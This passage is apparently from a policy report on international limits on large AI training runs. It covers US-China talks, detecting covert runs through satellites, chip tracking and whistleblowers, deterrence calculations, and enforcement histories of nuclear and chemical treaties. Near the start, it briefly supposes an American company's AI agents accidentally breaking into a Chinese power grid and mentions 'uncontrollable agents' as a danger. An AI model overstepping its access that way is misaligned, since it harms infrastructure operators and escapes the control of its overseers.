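For dangers that cross borders, the administration offers direct talks with China. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed on a regular AI dialogue and an "incident line". Bessent wanted the two sides to agree next on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Trump and Xi confirmed the channel at their Washington summit later that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

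The line could be useful in an emergency, such as an American company's agents accidentally breaking into a Chinese power grid. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. The same article raises the questions of whether the two governments have defined an "incident" and who answers at each end. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis.

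The United States and China made modest progress in November. On the 10th, Bessent outlined plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government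 has explained how anyone would check compliance or which operations count as major.

Officials had scheduled the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have announced a result by 5 December.

None of this obliges either country to declare a training run. A government accused of hiding one could use the channel to explain itself, but its accuser would have to take its word.

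### Sovereignty and military secrets

A government that accepts an international limit on training also lets foreigners judge whether it has complied. Kratsios objects that no American elected those foreigners. Inspections could also expose military secrets. To rule out a forbidden run at a defence data centre, an inspector would have to learn something about what the armed forces compute there, and could take that knowledge home. A treaty that exempted military sites would avoid this risk but give every government an obvious place to hide a run.

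The former OECD official's essay in IPS Journal has a good answer to the sovereignty objection. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, countries may write different laws as long as the results are comparable. A technical body assesses each country, and the members approve its report by consensus minus one, so a single government can't block it. Parliaments keep control of their own laws but not of how those laws are judged. An AI organisation with this voting rule would also avoid a weakness in Trager's plan, under which the United States or China might veto a finding against itself. Having its own experts and budget would partly answer Kratsios's doubt about competence.

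Military secrets are harder to deal with. Under the START treaty of 1991, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, and the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. That worked because the inspectors only needed a number. An inspector looking for a covert training run needs to know what the chips are computing, which may itself be the military secret.

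### The leader's lead

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose that lead by overregulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). But Trump told the General Assembly that the country was ahead "by a lot". He also said that whoever wins in superintelligence wins overall. If he is right about that, the leading country gives up a great deal by slowing down.

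This is a strong argument against a pause that only Americans observe. It is weaker against a limit on both countries, though Beijing might refuse one that froze the American lead. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, by the Harvard fellow Shlomit Wagman (2026), proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two governments would not have to trust each other, but each would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained.

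That confidence has to come from verification, which Leicht and Singer (2026) describe as a nascent science in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* If China could hide a three-month run while American companies stood still, it might close a third to a half of the lead that Sacks described. The argument about the lead therefore depends partly on detection, because a leader would risk much less by agreeing to a limit if inspectors could reliably find large runs within a few weeks.

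### Capture

Companies and governments would have good reason to try to capture an authority that could approve or forbid training runs. The leading companies employ many of the people who understand frontier training, so the authority would probably recruit staff from those companies and depend on them for information. Rival governments could also assemble a hostile majority, much as Russia won November's vote on its AI resolution over Western opposition.

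The Security Council's September session does little to ease this fear. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The scientist Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside both the industry and government.

Critics of the accord reply that self-regulation is at least as easy to capture. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that the accord lets AI firms define safety on their own terms and sets no consequences for a breach. This is a fair reply about companies, but it doesn't remove the danger from rival states. A veto would protect each great power from a hostile majority, but would also let it shield its own violations from enforcement.

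### Surveillance

To find hidden training runs, an authority would need to know who owns large groups of chips, who rents them and roughly what for. A government could use such records to spy on foreign competitors or harass a domestic critic's company, and an international database would give more people access to them.

One way to limit the danger is to monitor very little. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an article in The Indian Express by an Indian defence and technology adviser, proposes international monitoring of computing power only for the most capable systems, alongside broader measures such as binding national law, agreed thresholds for testing and mandatory incident reporting. A register that started at 30,000 chips would list large companies and government agencies. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would reach university departments, where the objection is much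 more serious. Even a register that started with a high threshold may not stay limited to large organisations, because the authority would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved.

### Software and uranium

Støre and Stubb both have the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind, but its methods depend on being able to weigh uranium. The agency treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors weigh what a country has and look for shortfalls. If somebody steals model weights, the owner still has them, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Developers in Asia, Africa and Latin America already build applications on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

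International rules on software have also been slow to develop. A UN expert group on cyberspace first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, as the Indian Express article recounts. Its successor talks broke down in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. The UN now has a permanent forum on the subject, but it still can't impose binding rules.

Supporters of an agency answer that it would count chips, which are physical and scarce. This argument is convincing for very large training runs but much less so for finished models, which inspectors could hardly track. The slow pace may reflect a lack of urgency more than any property of software. Governments set up the International Energy Agency about a year after the oil embargo of 1973, and the IPS Journal essay cites this as proof that they can move quickly in a crisis.

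### China's proposed organisation

China officially favours international governance of AI. In last year's Security Council debate, its vice foreign minister backed a central role for the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework. The same document stresses national sovereignty and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains. That objection is aimed fairly clearly at American chip controls.

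In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China wanted it to promote joint research, help poorer countries build their AI industries, and align national rules and technical standards more closely while respecting differences between countries. An action plan that China published at the same time calls for common risk testing and sharing information about threats. The offer appeals to many developing countries, partly because China presents AI as a matter of their right to develop.

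Beijing's outline gave the organisation no inspectors, training threshold or penalties. The organisation could help governments agree on a safety test, but it could not enter a data centre or stop a training run. China has also shown little interest in stopping runs. When Amodei called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think China's position could change if Chinese companies start to see serious dangers in their own models. China and the United States disagree about how much the UN should do, but neither has offered to let an international body supervise its training runs.

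## Whether a covert training run would be found in time

Inspectors, regulators and rival governments would have to discover a covert training run before somebody copied the finished model to a drive and the chips returned to uncontroversial work. Public evidence suggests that outsiders would probably notice a very large undeclared site but could easily miss a small one. Violations therefore become harder to catch as a government lowers the limit on training.

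### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divides detection into three tasks: checking that monitored sites comply with the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. It estimates how each task changes as a violation requires fewer chips.

Covert training is easiest to detect at monitored sites. Inspectors can install cameras, meter the power and network traffic, rerun samples of the work the operator declared and, as a last resort, have the power cut off. They do all this chip by chip, so lowering the limit on training makes the job more expensive but not impossible.

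Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. These include TSMC, ASML and the only three producers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Auditors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and governments could stop production at any plant that kept the auditors out. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

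Hidden chips are harder because inspectors do not know where to look. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a government can easily show that a data centre exists, but struggles to show that no others do. As algorithms improve, a violator needs fewer chips, so the site shrinks, uses less power, employs fewer people and might fit in more buildings. For these reasons Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. A good system for tracking new chips would help, since inspectors would then only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began.

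They judge that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips has no distinctive cooling.

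The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single piece of open research, a data-centre classifier by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four sites is a very small sample, and a better-funded effort might recognise smaller sites. But recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching an entire country for one.

Electricity records could help, but only if the utility cooperates, and they become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Above that lower threshold, a great many shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges also draw power around the clock.

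### What researchers have found, and what spies might add

The research group Epoch AI has tried to locate the world's largest AI data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found sites holding 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. It also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

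Epoch AI looked only for very large sites, and most owners have no reason to conceal theirs, so the 15% figure does not mean that owners are hiding the other 85%. The ownership figure is a better guide to how a chip register might begin, although knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the remaining chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is very loose. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would hold only 0.05% of the world's total, so a worldwide count would have to be almost perfect to rule one out.

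Intelligence services can detect more than researchers because they have better satellites, intercept communications and recruit informants. They do not publish what they find, so the public results show the least that a capable government could detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

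Finding the building also does not reveal what its chips are computing. Harack and colleagues think spying can reveal a programme's broad features, such as its investments in chips and power, but is unlikely to give a rival reliable access to the details of its computations. This adds to the doubts about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, since a would-be saboteur might not know whether a data centre was training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

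### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips over hunting for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at splitting a training run among several sites. If this continues, inspectors who look only for enormous buildings will miss some large runs.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can account for the work those chips do. The operator keeps a log, and inspectors repeat some of the logged work on computers that both sides trust. They check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. An alternative is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips, so that the groups can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together.

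Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover every kind of violation, so a violator would have to get past all six. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements because they expect that a determined state could evade both.

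Most of the technical layers are not ready. Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research, although inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, and think governments could verify rules about training in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This would require monitoring equipment in the data centres and a neutral computing site, secured by both sides, where tests could run without exposing either side's secrets. Both reports assume that governments want the system to work and will let inspectors in.

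### Asking the people who know

Whistleblower programmes and interviews require no new technology, so governments could start using them soonest. A large training project also involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Builders, suppliers and maintenance staff might also notice something.

If each of 300 people independently had a 0.2% chance of reporting a hidden run, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%. With a team of 50, it would be about 10%. Real colleagues do not decide independently, and a government would choose people it trusted, so these figures are probably too high for a secret military project. Still, the chance of a report depends heavily on team size, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

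One proposal is for developers to regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that an informant would not stand out. Employees could compare their employer's declarations with what they knew from their own work. Paying informants might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their tips, and awarded about $600 million in 2023.

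Interviews can also catch people who don't intend to inform. Inspectors can question colleagues separately and look for contradictions, though a well-prepared group may give consistent answers. A reliable lie detector would make interviews much more effective, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because governments could abuse it.

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews are likely to be effective, and cite their long use elsewhere. Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone, but useful alongside technical checks. The more cautious view seems right for a state project, where an informant may face prison or worse. But these methods could well be the best available for a company whose staff can resign and move abroad.

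### How long a violator needs

Baker and colleagues report that developers commonly get about 50% of a chip's theoretical top speed in training, more than the 40% assumed so far. At that rate, an H100 performs about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years, to reach the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft treaty would ban. MIRI estimates about half that time, which would fit chips working at 8-bit precision, where an H100 is roughly twice as fast.

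| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Would satellites notice the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 400 years | No |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 234 days | 64 years | No |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6.4 years | Doubtful |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | 234 days | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days | Very probably |

The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis and assumes that the owner makes no effort to hide the site.

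If inspectors need three weeks to get from a first suspicion to a firm conclusion, they are fast enough to catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips. Even if nobody suspected anything until the run was half finished, the inspectors would reach their conclusion about three months before it ended. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips could break it in 2.3 days. Under MIRI's draft, that run would be over before the accused government had to explain itself.

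A site with 1,000 chips may be the most difficult case for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because it could reach that limit in 23 days and satellites might well miss it. The same site would need more than six years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the higher limit would be far easier to enforce. Inspectors would have four years to stop a cluster of 16 chips from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would probably never know it existed.

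How often nuclear inspectors need to visit a country depends partly on its "breakout time", roughly how long it would take to make a weapon. By the same logic, a site with 10,000 chips under a 10²⁴ FLOP limit would need a visit every two days. Continuous monitoring would be more practical at known sites, and MIRI's draft requires it.

Monitoring would also have to be very accurate. At 50% of top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If the operator's log left out 1% of that work, the missing portion would be enough for a training run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI's draft would ban. Baker and colleagues concede that external sensors are most suitable where a small undeclared share of the work is not a major concern.

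Inspectors who were unsure could ask for the chips to be switched off while they investigated. Baker and colleagues reserve this for extreme cases because of the cost. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle for three weeks would cost about $10 million, which is modest for a leading company but irritating if the suspicion proved false. Asking for an explanation, or examining one part of the site more closely, would be cheaper but would let a forbidden run continue. All of these options require inspectors to have found the site first.

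Checks could also be more frequent, but Baker and colleagues estimate that halving the time to detection would roughly double the cost of most methods. They doubt that saving a few hours would matter if governments then took days to decide what to do. Harack and colleagues add that the inspecting side wants to see records quickly, while the inspected side may prefer to release them late, when they reveal less about its current work. A delay of several weeks might protect military secrets, but some runs would be over by then.

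These times cover only the final run. A violator first has to obtain chips, power and engineers, and usually carries out many smaller experiments. Investigators who noticed those preparations could have months of warning. For a short run, this evidence is much more likely to arrive in time than anything they learn after training begins.

The available time also shrinks during an agreement if both sides keep buying chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Both countries' computing power doubles every six months, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. As that time shortens, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to at least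 one side. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

These dates depend on Gan's assumptions about what each government wants and how fast its research would go, so they should not be read as forecasts. The trend is still convincing, and a training limit that does not restrict chip purchases will need stricter monitoring every year.

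### How likely detection has to be

Detection does not have to be certain to deter a violator. Suppose a government would gain G from a hidden run. Others find the run in time with probability p, and then punish the government with probability q. Punishment removes the gain and costs the government a further L. On average, cheating brings in

(1 − pq)G − pqL.

The government is better off complying if this is below zero, which means

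pq > G/(G + L).

If L is four times G, pq must exceed 0.2. If others punish half of the violations they find in time, p must exceed 0.4, and if they punish a quarter, p must exceed 0.8. If they punish a fifth or fewer, even perfect detection cannot deter the violator. Past treaties give some idea of how often governments punish violations.

A 40% chance of detection may be within reach for large sites. Two independent methods that each had a 25% chance of finding a run in time would together have a 44% chance. But the methods may not be independent, since a government that takes care to hide from satellites is likely to choose its staff carefully too. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will cheat wherever detection is weakest. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres therefore does little to deter a government that can train its model elsewhere.

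Finding a covert run after it ends can still help deter it. Let r be the chance that others find the run only after it ends, and suppose they can then impose the penalty L but cannot remove the gain G. With L at four times G and q at 0.5, deterrence requires 2.5p + 2r > 1. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the run in time, r must be more than 25%. Investigators should therefore keep looking for evidence of old violations, at least where the penalty is much larger than the gain.

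False accusations weaken deterrence because governments that comply can be penalized too. If an honest government had a 10% chance of being accused, and others imposed the penalty in half of those cases, p would have to rise from 0.4 to 0.48. An inspectorate that lowered its standard of proof to catch more violators could lose some of the benefit by accusing more honest governments.

### What inspection games add

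The calculation so far treats the chance of detection as fixed, but inspectors also decide how often to look. Economists model this as an inspection game, and Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) set out the standard version in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. Inspecting costs k, and catching a violator is worth r to the inspector (not the r used above). Inspections would waste money if nobody cheated, but without them, violators would gain by cheating. In equilibrium, each side randomizes its choice, with probabilities that leave the other no better option.

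Assuming that every inspection of a cheater leads to punishment, inspectors look with probability G/(G + L), the same threshold as before, where G is the gain from cheating and L is the penalty. Violators cheat with probability k/r, where k is the cost of an inspection and r is the value of catching a violation, so the rate of cheating does not depend on the penalty. For example, if an inspection costs $10 million and catching a violation is worth $100 million, violators cheat 10% of the time. Raising the penalty from four times the gain to nine times halves the inspection rate, from 20% to 10%. The drop in inspections offsets the heavier penalty, and the rate of cheating stays the same.

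Researchers call this the "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments cited by *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), heavier penalties reduced inspection, but offenders also responded to them more than the theory predicts. Ishikawa and Fontanari reach a related result with a model in which people copy others who do better than they do. In this model, both very heavy and light penalties can eliminate cheating, while moderate ones work worst. A model of imitation in large groups may offer some insight into companies, but it is a poor guide to a contest between the United States and China.

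The paradox arises because inspectors can reconsider each inspection when the time comes. A body with a fixed budget and a duty to inspect would avoid much of it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes that delegating the work to a separately rewarded supervisor can make a promise to inspect believable, though the supervisor might collude with the people it watches. This supports routine inspections that need no further approval. Under MIRI's draft, a violator could still hope that one of the two Council members would block a challenge inspection.

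### When deterrence fails

A government may think that the gain from a hidden run would be decisive. If G is nine times as large as the worst penalty, pq must exceed 0.9 to deter it, which no existing method of detection could support. Harack and colleagues explain that rivals who expect to deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate, because each can punish cheating later. A government that expects its new model to give it permanent dominance has little reason to worry about later punishment. Others might also hesitate to punish it once it had such a model, which would lower q when it most needed to be high.

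The violator may also keep the gain G even after suffering the penalty L, if a copy of the weights remains or the engineers remember how they trained the model. Deterrence then requires pq > G/L. With L at four times G and q at 0.5, the chance of detection needed rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no chance of detection is high enough. Stopping a run before it finishes is therefore much more valuable than punishing the violator later, unless the available penalties are very large.

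A government that fears its rival is already training in secret may cheat even when it expects to gain little, because it may see a hidden run of its own as insurance. A larger penalty does not address that fear, but inspections might if they show that the rival is complying.

Even successful deterrence leaves some risk. If the chance of detection were 41%, a government that misjudged the odds and went ahead would still have a 59% chance of finishing before it was discovered. Governments have sometimes accepted such odds. According to Harack and colleagues, they agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. But if a single hidden project could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, inspectors would have to find nearly every dangerous run in time. The public evidence gives little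 reason to think they could do so once a few thousand chips are enough for such a run.

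## What treaties have done to states caught cheating

In arms control, serious penalties have usually been slow, and a penalty that comes years after the violation is a weak deterrent. Governments have caught several states hiding nuclear or chemical weapons programmes, but they often took years to agree on a response. North Korea finished its first bomb during one such delay.

### The legal tools, from mild to severe

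The mildest penalties take away the benefits of membership. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors safeguards agreements, in which countries promise to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for equipment and materials back. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights.

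Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, in *IAEA safeguards sanctions*, point out that the IAEA's own sanctions amount to withdrawing nuclear help. A country that can manage without that help loses little. An AI treaty body that could only withhold chips and technical advice would have the same weakness against a country that made its own chips.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes a little further. If a member misses a deadline for correcting a violation, the conference of all members can restrict or suspend its rights, including its right to vote. If the violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the conference can recommend joint measures such as sanctions, but each government decides whether to adopt them. The conference refers the most serious cases to the UN.

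Members can also stop applying a treaty to a violator. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, allows this after a "material breach", meaning an unjustified rejection of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If the other members all agree, they can suspend or end the treaty for the violator alone or for everyone. A member that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every member's position, any member can suspend its own obligations. The Convention normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency.

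A government that suspended a cap on AI training could then train larger models itself. This would reduce the violator's advantage but also undo the cap. The INF Treaty, which banned American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles, ended this way. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and suspended the treaty in February 2019. Russia immediately did the same, and within months neither country was bound by the ban.

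Countermeasures are faster because a wronged state can take them without anyone's permission. It must normally call on the violator to comply first, keep the response proportionate, and stop once the violator complies. In May 1978, for example, France blocked a Pan Am flight to Paris because the airline had switched to a smaller aircraft in London. Within four weeks, American regulators had ordered a ban on some Air France flights, and the two governments agreed to arbitration the day before the ban was due to start. The arbitrators found the American response lawful. A government that discovered a covert training run could similarly suspend a trade commitment to the violator, but only if the run broke an obligation owed to that government.

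The UN Security Council has the strongest legal powers. If it finds a threat to peace, it can use Chapter VII of the UN Charter to order sanctions that every UN member must apply, or to authorise force. This takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. The United States and China, which have by far the most AI chips, could therefore each veto any penalty against themselves.

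### How often the tools have been used

VCDNP's *Diversion and non-compliance* (2022), a report from a Vienna research centre, lists six states that the IAEA Board had found in non-compliance with their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had disclosed their own violations, and the Board reported them to the Security Council only for its information. It reported Syria in 2011 over a reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier, and the Council took no action. Only North Korea and Iran later faced new Security Council sanctions over their nuclear programmes. Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait.

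Six cases are too few to reliably estimate the chance of punishment. They also leave out violators nobody caught and governments that considered cheating but decided against it. But they show how long each step can take.

### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In the early 1980s it began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Some of the work was done at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. They had access only to the parts Iraq had declared, and they found nothing wrong.

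The programme came to light after about nine years, because Iraq lost a war. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and kept its trade sanctions in place until Iraq complied. In late June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. Iraq admitted to the programme on 7 July, and the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance on 18 July.

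The inspectors then demolished the main nuclear weapons buildings, removed the weapons-usable uranium and supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. Even so, Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995, when it admitted part of it in July and much more after a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected in August. Getting these admissions took four years, even though the inspectors had nearly unlimited rights and Iraq was under a trade embargo.

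Iraq stopped cooperating with the UN inspectors in October 1998 in a dispute over access to sensitive sites and over its complaint, partly justified, that the United States was using the inspections to spy. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British bombing, and did not return for almost four years.

After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed most of its undeclared chemical stockpile that year. Inspections, sanctions and military pressure had worked, but hardly anyone outside Iraq could be sure, because Iraq had carried out much of the destruction without witnesses. A government that deleted an illegal model in private would have the same difficulty, because it could show inspectors an empty drive but could not prove that it had kept no other copy.

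### North Korea, from 1993 to the bomb

Detection was much quicker in North Korea. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Within months, IAEA chemists analyzed samples and found that it had separated plutonium at least three times. American satellite images showed what looked like two hidden waste sites. In February 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection of both, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April.

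The Security Council responded in May with a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider. China abstained, and the resolution contained no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the following month, but the dispute over inspections continued. The IAEA imposed the first penalty in June 1994, cutting off most of its technical assistance to North Korea. The country left the agency three days later.

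The Clinton administration considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon but negotiated instead. In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years and could confirm that the freeze was holding. The deal limited the programme far more than any penalty had, but it did not cover the whole country. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium elsewhere. The deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT immediately.

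The IAEA Board reported North Korea's case to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council unanimously ordered the first UN sanctions against the country's nuclear programme, thirteen and a half years after the IAEA's original finding.

The sanctions grew much heavier after later tests, but North Korea kept building weapons. Enforcement has since weakened. In March 2024, a Russian veto ended fourteen years of monitoring by a UN panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

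The Security Council can evidently act within a week when its permanent members agree, but they agreed only after a nuclear explosion. For a covert training run, the equivalent might be the release or first use of the finished model, and by then others may already have copies of the weights.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and more than 1,400 by some counts. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia then proposed that Syria, its ally, join the Chemical Weapons Convention and hand over its stockpile. On 27 September, 37 days after the attack, the Security Council made the plan binding and said it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria failed to comply. By June 2014, ships had removed the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared.

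This happened so quickly because a credible threat of force coincided with an offer that Syria's main protector could support. But Syria had kept some of its weapons and went on using them. Its air force dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people, and three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase used in the attack. That strike did not prevent another chemical attack at Douma in April 2018, and the United States, Britain and France launched more strikes within a week.

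Russia and China vetoed the promised UN sanctions, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, had to rely on its own penalties. In April 2020, its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it was hiding, and Syria let the deadline pass. In April 2021, the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's vote and its right to hold office in the organisation, a penalty they had never imposed before. The suspension came four years after the attacks, and i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls it largely symbolic.

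The truth about the stockpile came out only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. His government had declared chemical weapons at 26 sites, but the OPCW thinks there may have been another 100, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In May 2026, inspectors working with the new government found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November that the new authorities had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and that in August the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first verified destruction of declared weapons in Syria since 2014.

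The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026, by consensus according to Eyon (2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). The suspension had given members something to offer a cooperative government, though it had no obvious effect on the previous government's behaviour.

### Iran, from discovery to the 2015 deal

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The US government already knew about at least some of the activity. IAEA inspectors visited the sites in February 2003 and found that Iran had hidden uranium imports, enrichment experiments and a small amount of plutonium separation. According to the State Department, Iran had concealed its activities for nearly 20 years.

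The Board could have reported Iran to the Security Council that autumn. It held back because Iran had promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005. The Board found it in non-compliance in September but did not report it until February 2006. The first UN sanctions followed in December 2006, four years and four months after the public disclosure. An AI developer could have completed 17 consecutive three-month training runs in that time.

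The delay was partly deliberate, since the Board used the threat of a referral to get some concessions. Two days after the referral, however, Iran announced that it would stop applying its wider inspection agreement. It also expanded from a few hundred centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013.

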